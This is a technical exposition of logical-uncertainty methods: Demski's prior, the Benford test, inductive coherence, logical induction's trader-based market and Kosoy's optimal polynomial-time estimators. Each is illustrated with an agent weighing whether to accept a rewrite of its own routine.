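Demski's distribution doesn't always learn from examples. It gives positive probability to every sentence consistent with T. If T is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, these include the sentence that T contains a contradiction. So although T proves, for each proof, that it doesn't end in a contradiction, the probability that no proof does stays below 1 however many the agent checks.

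Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a distribution that would become certain of a general law after seeing all its instances. They used a condition of Gaifman's,

$$P(\forall x\,\phi(x)) = \lim_{n\to\infty} P\big(\phi(0) \land \dots \land \phi(n)\big),$$

here written for the whole numbers. After n instances, the probability of the law is P(∀xφ(x)) divided by the probability of those instances together. Gaifman's condition makes the two equal in the limit, so the ratio goes to 1 as long as the law started above 0. The law therefore needs some initial probability, but Hutter and colleagues found that giving some to every satisfiable sentence conflicts with Gaifman's condition. They settled for a narrower class of sentences.

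One way to build such a distribution starts with interpretations, which are mathematical structures that make each sentence true or false. For every sentence that must have positive probability, we choose a suitable interpretation in which it is true, and we give the chosen interpretations positive weights that sum to 1. A sentence's probability is then the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which it is true.

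This distribution exists, but no program can even approximate it. This follows from a result that Will Sawin and Demski proved at a workshop in 2013, in a report that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) released the next year. A Π₁ statement has the form "every number passes this check", where the check is one a program can carry out. A Π₂ statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y together pass this check". For example, "this program eventually stops on every input" is Π₂, and an agent might well want to know whether it is true of a rewrite. Sawin and Demski showed that if a program's estimates converge to 1 on every true Π₁ statement and obey some plausible coherence conditions, then they converge to arbitrarily low values on some short, true Π₂ statements.

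No fixed positive probability, whether 0.01 or anything smaller, can be a lower bound for every true Π₂ statement. If "for every x there is a y" is false, then for some x no y works. That is a true Π₁ statement, so it gets probability 1, and coherence requires the Π₂ statement to get 0. Suppose every true Π₂ statement got at least 0.01. A program could then tell the true ones from the false ones by watching whether the estimates settle above or below 0.005. By a classical theorem, no program can do this, even if it may change its answer any finite number of times.

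Demski's distribution can be approximated by a program, but it may never become certain of a true general law. The distribution of Hutter and colleagues does become certain, but no program can approximate it, so only Demski's is useful to an agent that has to run on a computer.

### Why coherence is the wrong target

Both distributions are coherent, so they must give F a probability of 1 or 0, not 0.7, because F covers finitely many inputs and a long enough list of comparisons would settle it. The same is true of any claim about what a halting program prints, since a step-by-step record of the run amounts to a proof of its output. *Inductive Coherence* describes a coherent distribution as what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever. How such a distribution is constructed affects only the probabilities of statements that T can never settle.

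A program that approaches a coherent distribution can at least hold intermediate values as it runs. Let M_n(φ) be its estimate of φ at stage n. Requiring M_n(φ) to converge to the right value does not constrain the estimate at any particular stage, so the program could give probability 1 to both "this run prints 0" and "this run prints 1" until the run finishes, and correct itself only then.

The early values in Demski's approximation can be arbitrary, because they depend on how the agent happens to phrase the question. In Hahn's version, "not F" is one symbol longer than F and so half as likely to come up. If the search has not yet connected F with anything else, F gets about 2/3, and the agent accepts the rewrite because that is above the break-even point of 0.6. If the agent had started with G, "the new routine does worse on some input", and written F as "not G", F would have got about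 1/3 and the agent would have refused the rewrite.

### The Benford test

When an agent can't work out an answer, it can look at how often similar statements have turned out to be true. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) makes this idea precise using a fast-growing sequence of numbers, written 3↑ⁿ3. The first is 3³, or 27, and the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of the third, which is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on) with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.

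The numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are all powers of 3, and the first digits of the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, which means the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For d = 1 the frequency is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, so this is a reasonable probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1". A program passes the Benford test if its probabilities for these statements approach log₁₀ 2 as n grows and it produces each one within a time limit far too short for computing the digit.

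A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the code. The generalised test prevents this by requiring the right limit on every sequence of statements whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p. Every statement in it must be provable or refutable, and a program must be able to recognise its members quickly. In addition, no quick program W may pick out a part of the sequence where the frequency of truth is noticeably different. If r(m, W) is the frequency among the first m statements that W picks, then

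$$|r(m,W) - p| < \frac{c\,K(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where K(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant. A real biased coin would almost surely stay within a bound of this kind. (That the leading digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form such a pattern is a conjecture, but a plausible one.)

The algorithm that passes the test looks for a reference class. To estimate statement number N, it considers programs X that pick out a class containing the statement, and programs Y that might expose a subclass with a different frequency. It takes the statements that both programs accept and that it has had time to settle. If there are Q of them and a fraction F_Q is true, a candidate probability P gets the score

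$$B(X,Y,P) = \max\left(K(X),\ \frac{|F_Q - P|\sqrt{Q}}{K(Y)\sqrt{\log\log Q}}\right),$$

and the algorithm returns the P that minimises the largest score any Y can force, when the best X is allowed to answer each Y. A low score requires a simple class whose record fits P.

Suppose F belongs to a class of similar statements about rewrites, and 70 per cent of those settled so far are true. Let X be 50 bits long and Y 10 bits. For P = 0.7, the second term is always 0. For P = 0.55, it is about 1 after 10,000 settled cases, about 9 after a million and about 88 after a hundred million. Both candidates score 50 on this pair until the second term for 0.55 exceeds 50, after which 0.7 has the better score. That is a reason to prefer 0.7, though an agent would rarely have so many cases.

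The proof uses the program Z that recognises the whole pattern. If P is close to p, choosing X = Z keeps the score below some constant C for every Y. If P is wrong by a fixed amount, choosing Y = Z eventually prevents any X from keeping the score below C. This is because only finitely many programs X are shorter than C bits, and for each of them the gap between F_Q and P, multiplied by the square root of Q, eventually raises the score above C. The algorithm's answers must therefore converge to p.

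In the published version, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that their algorithm is too slow for practical use and is not designed to satisfy the rules of probability as computing power grows. It might estimate A, "A implies B" and B from three different reference classes and assign them probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, which together violate those rules.

### Inductive coherence

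*Inductive Coherence* starts from the other end and asks a series of estimates to respect logical relations before the agent has proved them. Call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can write out the nth one in time polynomial in n. An approximation M is inductively coherent if

1. M_n(⊥) approaches 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction;
2. M_n(φ_n) converges whenever the sequence φ_n is quickly computable and T proves that each sentence implies the next;
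3. M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) approaches 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and T proves, for each n, that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

Most of the useful consequences come from the third condition. Putting ⊥ in the third place implies that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must approach a sum of 1. Putting ⊥ in two places implies that if a program can quickly list a sequence of theorems φ_n, then M_n(φ_n) approaches 1, even if the lengths of the shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. Suppose F_n is the claim that the nth version of a routine is at least as good as the one before. If a quick program generates these claims and they are all provable, the agent will come to believe them well before it could check the routine on all the relevant inputs.

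An ordinary approximation can take arbitrarily long to learn each theorem, but here a single deadline applies to the whole list. Demski's process samples single sentences. To meet the deadline, Garrabrant and colleagues instead sample random programs that each print a list of claims, and they keep a program's claims if they find no contradiction with those already kept. A short program that prints only theorems has a fixed positive chance of being drawn each time, so with enough draws it is almost certain to be in the sample. Once the search for contradictions has ruled out the earlier programs that conflict with it, the estimates include its whole list, even theorems that the process is far from being able to prove.

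The guarantee concerns the stage n at which the estimates become sensible, but it puts no useful limit on how long each stage takes. At stage n, the algorithm samples 2ⁿ programs and searches through proofs of length up to 2ⁿ, so even n = 100 is infeasible.

### Why the two were hard to combine

Inductive coherence does not require an agent to give 10 per cent probability to "the googolth digit of pi is a 7". The sum of the agent's estimates for the ten possible digits must converge to 1 along the sequence, but it could put nearly all the probability on one digit. The Benford algorithm estimates the digits' probabilities well if they look random to quick programs, but it lacks the guarantees about logical relations. In 2015 Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues asked whether any program could both pass the generalised Benford test and converge to a coherent distribution, and *Inductive Coherence*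 left the question open.

Coherence and the Benford test involve different limits. Coherence concerns the probability an agent assigns to a single sentence as it computes for longer, and it requires the probability of a provable sentence to converge to 1. The Benford test concerns a sequence of increasingly hard sentences, each of which the agent must estimate before it can decide whether the sentence is true. An agent can satisfy either property without satisfying the other.

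Sampling also seems a poor way to learn frequencies. A sampled program that predicts digit after digit risks a contradiction each time, and one wrong prediction eliminates it. A program that has not yet made a prediction can't have been eliminated this way. *A problem with the modified Demski prior*, a forum post about a sampling scheme of this kind, argues that programs making their first prediction will therefore outweigh those that have been learning the frequencies, so the agent's estimate will reflect guesses from programs with no track record.

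Another approach is to begin with reasonable probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule on each theorem as it comes in. Suppose A and B are independent and each has probability 0.5. Learning that A implies B removes the case where A is true and B is false, so P(A) drops to 1/3 and P(B) rises to 2/3. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, another post, builds on this effect to show that someone can push a statement's probability as far up or down as they like by choosing which theorems to present, even though all of them are true. Whoever supplied the proofs could therefore manipulate an agent that judged rewrites this way.

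Sam Eisenstat later found a prior, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, that resists this manipulation and converges to a coherent distribution. The prior again draws sentences at random, but treats the sequence as what the agent will be shown, so the agent updates both on a theorem's truth and on having seen it. Logical induction had already shown that one program can both learn frequencies and respect logical relations.

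## Logical induction: probabilities from a betting market

A bookmaker can make a certain profit from any agent that lacks a logical fact he knows, so requiring a bounded agent to avoid all Dutch books is too strict. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, instead allows the agent to lose bets to someone who knows more, but requires that no quick betting program can profit from it without limit. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents this condition as one answer to how confident an agent should be, before it has a proof, about what an unfamiliar program will do.

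### The criterion

On each day n, the agent gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1, and it must buy or sell shares of φ at that price. A share pays 1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. These prices are the agent's probabilities. The sequence of price lists is called a market, and a program must be able to compute it.

Another program, the deductive process, keeps a growing list of theorems. D_n is the finite list it has by day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it assigns true to everything in D_n and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may contain a contradiction that the deductive process has not yet exposed, so the definition does not assume logical omniscience.

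A trader is a sequence of betting strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n sees all prices up to and including that day's, and orders some number of shares ξ_j of each sentence φ_j it is interested in:

$$T_n = \sum_j \xi_j\,\big(\phi_j - P_n(\phi_j)\big).$$

A negative ξ_j is a sale. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out T_n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. A trader that bought a share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at any price from 0.5 upwards would trade at every price. If its orders were continuous, it would do nothing at some price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells.

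Write W(T) for the value of a set of trades T in world W. A trader exploits the market if the set

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The lower bound means that the trader only ever risks a fixed amount. The lack of an upper bound means that its possible winnings grow past any figure. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

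A trader can profit from buying sentences that the theory never proves or disproves. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3, spending 5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of theorems, those shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat this forever, so a logical inductor has to raise them.

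### A market with two traders

Let F_n again be the claim that the nth version of a routine is at least as good as the one before. Suppose that every F_n is provable. Suppose also, for now, that the proof of F_n arrives before the next day's trading.

An agent that hasn't noticed the pattern might price every new claim at 0.5. A trader called the pattern trader bets that every claim is true. It starts with 0.1 and orders 4w(1 − p) shares, where w is the money it has and p is the price. At a price of 0.5, it spends its whole 0.1 on 0.2 shares, which are worth 0.2 once the claim is proved. The trader exploits the market, because its money doubles every day and it never risks more than the original 0.1. After ten days it has 102.4.

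To avoid this, the agent has to let the price respond to the orders. Suppose there is also an even-odds trader, which treats each claim as a coin toss. It starts with 0.9 and orders 4w(0.5 − p) shares, so it sells whenever the price is above 0.5. The agent sets the price at which the two orders cancel:

$$0.1\,(1-p) + 0.9\,(0.5-p) = 0, \qquad p = 0.55.$$

The pattern trader buys 0.18 shares from the even-odds trader at 0.55 each. When the proof of F_1 arrives, the pattern trader gains 0.18 × 0.45 = 0.081, and the even-odds trader loses the same amount. The next day the pattern trader can place a bigger order, so the price is higher.

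| Day | Pattern trader's money | Even-odds trader's money | Price of that day's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.181 | 0.819 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.302 | 0.698 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.686 | 0.314 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.855 | 0.145 | 0.93 |

The price is always the average of the two traders' opinions, 1 and 0.5, weighted by their money. The pattern trader gains money as long as the price is below 1, but it can never have more than 1, the total the two traders started with. The price must therefore approach 1, and the pattern trader's winnings remove the mispricing it was profiting from. If F_6 had been false, the pattern trader would have lost more than half its money and the price of F_7 would have been 0.66.

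Proofs usually take longer than a day. Suppose the proof of F_n arrives on day 10ⁿ. The pattern trader puts nearly all its money into F_1, so it can't bet much again until day 10. If it then bets on F_10, it has to wait until day 10¹⁰. It could get results sooner by spreading its money over many claims, but the tenth proof still doesn't arrive until day 10¹⁰. The price eventually goes to 1, though this could take far longer than any real agent has.

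### The algorithm

A logical inductor must set prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, and there are infinitely many such traders. Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into a single trader and then find prices at which that trader can't profit.

The algorithm begins by listing the traders. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program M_k and a polynomial f_k. On day n it runs M_k for at most f_k(n) steps, and if M_k has not produced a valid strategy by then, trader k does nothing that day. Every efficiently computable trader is on this list. Trader k can't trade before day k, so the algorithm handles only n traders on day n.

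It then limits how much each trader can lose. For every whole number b, it makes a copy of the trader with a budget of b. The copy stops trading if it has already lost b in some plausible world. Otherwise it places a scaled-down version of the original order:

$$B_n = T_n \cdot \min_{W}\left[\max\left(1,\ \frac{-W(T_n)}{b + W\big(\sum_{i<n} T_i\big)}\right)\right]^{-1},$$

where W ranges over the worlds plausible on day n. Suppose the budget is 1, and in some plausible world the trader has already lost 0.6 and would lose another 0.8 on today's order. It has only 0.4 left in that world, so the copy halves the order. The algorithm needs copies with every budget because it can't work out in advance how much a successful trader will have to risk. If the trader's losses always stay below b, the copy with budget b trades exactly as the original does.

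The copies are then added together to form what the paper calls a trading firm:

$$\text{Firm}_n = \sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\, B_n^{k,b}.$$

The copy of trader k with budget b can cost the firm at most b × 2^(−k−b), so all the copies together can cost it at most 2. If one copy made unlimited profits, the firm's fixed share of them would also be unlimited, and the other copies' losses would be too small to cancel it. So if any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

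All that remains is to find prices that the firm can't exploit. Only finitely many sentences are in its orders on day n. Starting from any list of prices for them, the algorithm could adjust each one by the firm's order at those prices:

$$p_\phi \;\to\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p_\phi + \text{shares of } \phi \text{ ordered})\big).$$

The adjustment raises the price of anything the firm would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, so does the adjustment, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either orders nothing on a given sentence, buys it at 1 or sells it at 0, and none of these can make a profit in any world. In the two-trader market, the fixed point is 0.55.

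The exact fixed point may include irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n in any world. These gains add up to at most 1 over all days, so neither the firm nor any efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

### Patterns among provable facts

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm for just two: a program can run it, and quick traders can't exploit it. Ten others follow from the criterion. The proofs assume that a property fails and describe a trader that would profit from the failure. (The traders below are simplified, since some of them jump between buying and selling, and the full proofs smooth out the jumps.)

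Every sentence's price converges to a limit. If the price of φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy each time it was low and sell each time it was high, gaining at least 0.2 per cycle. So, unlike with Bayesian updating, nobody can push a sentence's probability up and down forever by choosing which theorems to present. The limits also form a coherent distribution, so the limit for F is 1 or 0, as it was with Demski's distribution. The useful results are therefore about the prices before the limit.

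One of them, provability induction, also held under inductive coherence. If a program can write out φ_n in time polynomial in n, and every φ_n is a theorem, then

$$P_n(\phi_n) \to 1.$$

If every φ_n is refutable, the prices go to 0. Suppose instead that every φ_n is provable, but P_n(φ_n) fell below 1 − ε on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least ε, and repeat. It would never risk more than 1, and its profits would grow without limit. The paper compares the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

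Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input. The price on day n of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" therefore approaches 1 as n grows, even if the run would take far longer than n days. In the same way, an agent could learn that a new routine always returns a legal plan.

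The agent can also learn whether programs halt. If a quick program lists other programs that all halt, the price of "the nth one halts" approaches 1, however long they take. If none of them ever halts, the agent may be unable to prove it, but it can still learn not to expect them to halt in any reasonable time. For any computable function f, the price of "the nth one halts within f(n) steps" goes to 0, because running the nth program for f(n) steps would prove that it doesn't halt within that time.

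A theory may neither prove nor refute a general law. The price of any such sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price went to 0, and a trader with a budget of 1 spent 0.5 when the price fell below 0.5, another 0.25 when it fell below 0.25, and so on. Each purchase would buy at least one share, so the trader would accumulate unlimited shares, each worth 1 in some plausible world. It could then gain without limit while risking only 1, which the logical induction criterion rules out. The same argument applied to the sentence's negation shows that the price can't go to 1.

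For example, if a theory is consistent, the price of "no proof with f(n) or fewer symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches 1 for every computable f, but the price of "the theory is consistent" stays below 1 in the limit. Logical inductors therefore don't satisfy Gaifman's condition, under which an agent becomes certain of a law after seeing all its instances. This matters for rewrites only if the agent asks about inputs of every size. F covers inputs only up to a certain size, so its price goes to 1 if it is true.

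### Facts that look random

Sometimes there is no quick pattern to find. Let φ_n be a sequence of sentences that a program can write out quickly, and suppose each is provable or refutable. Thm(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is a theorem and 0 otherwise. Weights w_n between 0 and 1 pick out part of the sequence, and a quick program may compute them using the market's prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if

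$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\mathrm{Thm}(\phi_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} = p$$

for every such choice of weights with an infinite sum. In that case P_n(φ_n) → p.

Suppose the price kept dropping below p − ε. A trader could buy shares whenever this happened. Its rule for choosing days depends only on the prices, so it is one of the allowed weightings, and a fraction p of the sentences it bets on are true. So it gains at least ε per share in the long run. The trader has to limit its unsettled bets at any one time, but this only slows its gains.

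The price of "this digit of pi is a 7" therefore approaches 0.1 along a sequence of digits that are too remote to compute and that no quick rule predicts. The prices for the ten possible digits also approach a sum of 1, as they do under inductive coherence. Otherwise, a trader could buy or sell one share of each sentence and keep the difference. The same argument applies to any fixed number of sequences in which exactly one sentence is true each day. The general theorem covers every linear relation that a program can list quickly. For example, if exactly three of seven claims are true each day, their prices approach a sum of 3, even if the agent can't tell which three are true.

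If F belongs to a sequence of claims about rewrites that are true with frequency 0.7 in a pseudorandom pattern, the prices of those claims approach 0.7. If a quick rule separates the true claims from the false ones, for example that rewrites of a certain kind usually fail, some trader uses the rule and the prices come to reflect it.

When the frequency of true sentences doesn't settle down, it is harder to judge the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. One unpredictable digit of pi determines whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. The right price for each is 0.5, but after a true block of a million, nearly all the sentences the agent priced at 0.5 have turned out to be true.

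The agent does better if it gets feedback. Suppose the weights pick out sentences far enough apart that a quick program can find out whether each one was true before the next comes up. Then

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\big(P_i(\phi_i) - \mathrm{Thm}(\phi_i)\big)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} \to 0,$$

which means that the agent's prices are right on average. This suits an agent that learns whether one rewrite worked before it judges the next. An agent that judges a thousand rewrites at once, all relying on the same unproved lemma, is in the same position as with the blocks and may be wrong about all of them together.

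### Expected values and later beliefs

To compare rewrites, the agent needs expected values as well as probabilities. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that the theory proves has exactly one value, such as the fraction of running time that the new routine saves on a given input. The agent's expectation of X on day n is

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} P_n\Big(\text{“}X > \tfrac{i}{n}\text{”}\Big).$$

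Suppose that on day 4 the prices of "X > 0", "X > 0.25", "X > 0.5" and "X > 0.75" are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The expectation is their average, 2.4/4, or 0.6. The more obvious method, weighting each possible value of X by its probability, could give a result above 1, because early prices may give high probabilities to several incompatible values.

These expectations converge, and they come to obey the usual rules for expected values. If the theory proves that Z_n = aX_n + bY_n for each n, the expectation of Z_n approaches a times the expectation of X_n plus b times the expectation of Y_n. If X_n is 1 when φ_n is true and 0 otherwise, its expectation approaches the price of φ_n.

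An agent that may think for longer also has to decide how far to trust what it will believe later. Let f(n) be some day after n, such that a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Theorem 4.12.1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n)\text{”}\big) \to 0.$$

So the agent's expectation today comes to equal what it expects its later expectation to be. Suppose X cost 0.5 today and a contract paying the price of X on day f(n) cost 0.6. A trader could buy X, sell the contract and keep the 0.1 difference. On day f(n), it would sell X for exactly what it owes on the contract.

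Theorem 4.12.2 is the same result for probabilities: P_n(φ_n) approaches today's expectation of P_{f(n)}(φ_n). An agent that expects a check to raise P(F) on average should therefore raise P(F) before running it. The check that is right 90 per cent of the time fits this rule, because the agent's probabilities for F after a pass and after a fail, weighted by the chance of each result, average to the original 0.7.

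The next theorem, 4.12.3, extends this to cases in which the agent counts X_n only if its later prices turn out a certain way. For any weight w between 0 and 1 that a quick program can compute from the prices,

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}X_n\, w_{f(n)}\text{”}\big) - \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n)\, w_{f(n)}\text{”}\big) \to 0.$$

Now let the weight depend on whether the later price of φ_n is above some threshold p_n. Write I_n for a number that is 0 if P_{f(n)}(φ_n) is at most p_n, 1 if it is at least p_n + δ_n, and in between otherwise, where δ_n is a small positive number. Let 1(φ_n) be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if not. Then theorem 4.12.4 states that, apart from an error that goes to 0,

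$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbf{1}(\phi_n)\, I_n\text{”}\big) \;\ge\; p_n\,\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}I_n\text{”}\big).$$

Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will later give φ_n a probability above p_n, its probability for φ_n today is at least p_n. (I_n changes gradually because a sharp threshold would make the theorem false for some sentences about the agent's own prices.)

Suppose the agent plans to think about F until a later day and accept the rewrite if P(F) is then above the break-even point of 0.6. Ignoring the error, it expects F to be true in at least 60 per cent of the cases in which it accepts. By its current estimates, the plan therefore has an expected value of at least 0, before subtracting the loss from waiting. The theorem covers only later prices from the same logical inductor, so it gives the agent no reason to trust a successor that forms its beliefs in some other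 way.

### What the criterion leaves open

These results all describe what happens in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. It would still be one if someone set every price to 0 on day 23, or chose the prices for the first million days at random. The criterion therefore gives no guarantee to an agent that has to decide about one rewrite on one day. The actual algorithm may produce more sensible prices than these, but the theorems don't show that it does.

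Early prices can be inconsistent as well as wrong. In the paper's example, the price of "φ and ψ" on day 17 is 0.12 and the price of ψ is 0.01. The usual formula for conditional probability divides the first price by the second, which gives φ a probability of 1,200 per cent given ψ. The paper's definition caps it at 100 per cent.

The agent also cannot compute how long it must wait for a price to get close to its limit. If φ is provable, its limiting price is 1. If φ is not provable, the limit is at most 1 − C·2^(−κ(φ)), where C is a positive constant and κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence, a day after which the price stays within a chosen distance of its limit. The length of φ gives an upper limit on κ(φ), so the agent would know how close the price must be to its limit to tell the two cases apart. It could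 then decide, for every sentence, whether that sentence is provable, which no program can do.

The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. To test one list of prices, it has to check the firm's orders against every way of making the sentences in them true or false. For 30 sentences, that can mean about a billion cases, and if prices were whole numbers of cents, there would be about 10⁶⁰ lists to search. A better search could avoid much of this work, but no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time. If it could, a trader could also compute the day's prices in time to bet correctly on sentences about them.

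Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves a related result about ordinary price markets. For any trading program that always returns an exact position, another program can run it and move the price against it. If the trader buys one share at 100, the price can drop to 90, and if the trader then bets on a fall, the price can rise to 99, so the trader loses 10 and then 9. But a trader that can run the program setting the prices can profit at every step, as long as the price always moves. A logical inductor can likewise run all its traders' programs before it sets its prices. Unlike Svozil's market, it can't move prices against a trader forever, because its shares pay out according to which sentences are true.

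A logical inductor that needs less computation would have to withstand fewer traders. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest allowing only traders that run in time proportional to n², which would make the inductor faster but less capable. The choice of polynomial time is fairly arbitrary. The forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that the prices of an ordinary logical inductor, read only on days that get rapidly further apart, form a logical inductor that withstands exponential-time traders. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) makes progress on a simpler problem. Under an assumption from complexity theory, it gives an efficient method for predicting any sequence of symbols that an efficient randomised program generates, but the method does not assign probabilities to logical sentences.

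Some good sets of beliefs fail the criterion. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* considers an agent that somehow starts with a logical inductor's limiting prices and never changes them. Some sentences form a tree in which level m has 2^m sentences and exactly one of them is true. At least one sentence at each level costs no more than 2^(−m), so spending 1 on it could return at least 2^m. A trader can go through the tree, buying 1 unit's worth of each sentence in turn and selling it the next day at the same price. It never risks more than 1, but its possible winnings have no upper bound. A logical inductor prevents this by raising the price of a sentence when traders buy too much of it.

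The post proposes two weaker definitions of exploitation. Under the first, a trader would exploit the market only if the worlds in which its winnings are unlimited have positive total probability. Under the second, its winnings would have to grow towards infinity in some world. The trader in the example fails this second test because it is usually down 1 and only occasionally far ahead, but a reply sketches a different trader that would pass it against any constant prices. None of this does a real agent much harm, since it never reaches the limit, but it means that being hard to exploit is not the same as having accurate beliefs.

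An agent also can't safely average two logical inductors, according to *the set of logical inductors is not convex*. One inductor may price a sequence of sentences near 0.5, while another, which withstands slower traders, prices them near their true values of 0 or 1. The average is then near 0.75 for true sentences and 0.25 for false ones. Even a quick trader can tell from these prices which sentences are true, and profit by buying the true ones near 0.75 and selling the false ones near 0.25.

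Finally, logical induction doesn't choose which questions to think about. A good agent would compare the value of settling F with the value of other computations, but the algorithm sets prices for whatever sentences its traders bet on, whether or not the agent has a decision that depends on them. If the agent has an hour to decide about F, the algorithm may use that hour on other sentences.

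## Estimating under a fixed time budget

An agent with an hour to decide about F needs the best estimate it can reach in that hour. Logical induction doesn't guarantee such an estimate. Other methods start from the time limit or from the decision the agent has to make.

### The most accurate quick program

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines a bet on a number plate. A friend sees 7614829 on a passing car and offers you odds of 10 to 1 that it isn't prime. You can't factorise it in your head, but about 6 per cent of numbers that size are prime, and you can see that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. That raises the probability to a little over 20 per cent. You need only 1 in 11 to break even, so you should take the bet. (You would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

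To explain why the estimate was still a good one, Kosoy looks at a whole class of questions. Let D^k be a probability distribution over questions, where k sets their size, and let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a program that has to answer in time polynomial in k. Its error is the average squared distance from the truth:

$$\mathrm{err}_k(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^k}\big[(P(k,x) - f(x))^2\big].$$

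P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

$$\mathrm{err}_k(P) \le \mathrm{err}_k(Q) + \varepsilon(k),$$

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k^d for every d.

Suppose 70 per cent of the rewrites that an agent considers satisfy their version of F. Answering 0.7 every time has a mean squared error of 0.21, and answering 0.55 has an error of 0.2325, so 0.7 is better. If a quick program can sort the rewrites into two equal groups, where 95 per cent of the first and 45 per cent of the second satisfy their version of F, then answering 0.95 for the first group and 0.45 for the second cuts the error to about 0.148. With a break-even point of 0.6, the agent should then accept the rewrites in the first group and refuse those in the second.

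Sometimes no quick program can do better than giving the same estimate every time. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Kosoy shows that, for some yes-or-no questions about the input to such a function, a quick estimator that sees only the output can do no better than always answering 1/2, even though the output determines the answer.

Several laws of probability carry over to these estimators. Most of the proofs use a slightly different property, which is that no quick program S can predict P's errors. For every bounded, polynomial-time S,

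$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P(k,x) - f(x))\; S(k, x, P(k,x))\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon(k).$$

An estimator with this property is always optimal. The converse holds with the square root of ε in place of ε if programs may use a short advice string (extra information that depends on k but not on the question). In the table, L and M are statements about a question x.

| Law | Version for quick programs | Conditions |
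|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of the estimators for L and M is optimal for "L or M" | L and M exclude each other; no quick program can predict either estimator's errors |
| Conditional probability | The estimator for "L and M" divided by the one for M is optimal for L on questions where M holds | Errors as above; M is not too rare |
| Multiplication | The product of the estimators for L and M is optimal for "L and M" | Errors as above; L and M are independent in a formal sense, so that learning one doesn't help a quick program with the other |
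| Calibration | Among questions that get a probability from a to b, the fraction with the answer yes is also from a to b, give or take √(ε/α) | P is optimal; programs may use enough advice; α is the share of questions in that range |

The margin in the last row can be wide. If ε is 0.0001, the margin is 0.02 when a quarter of the questions fall in the range and 0.1 when only 1 per cent do.

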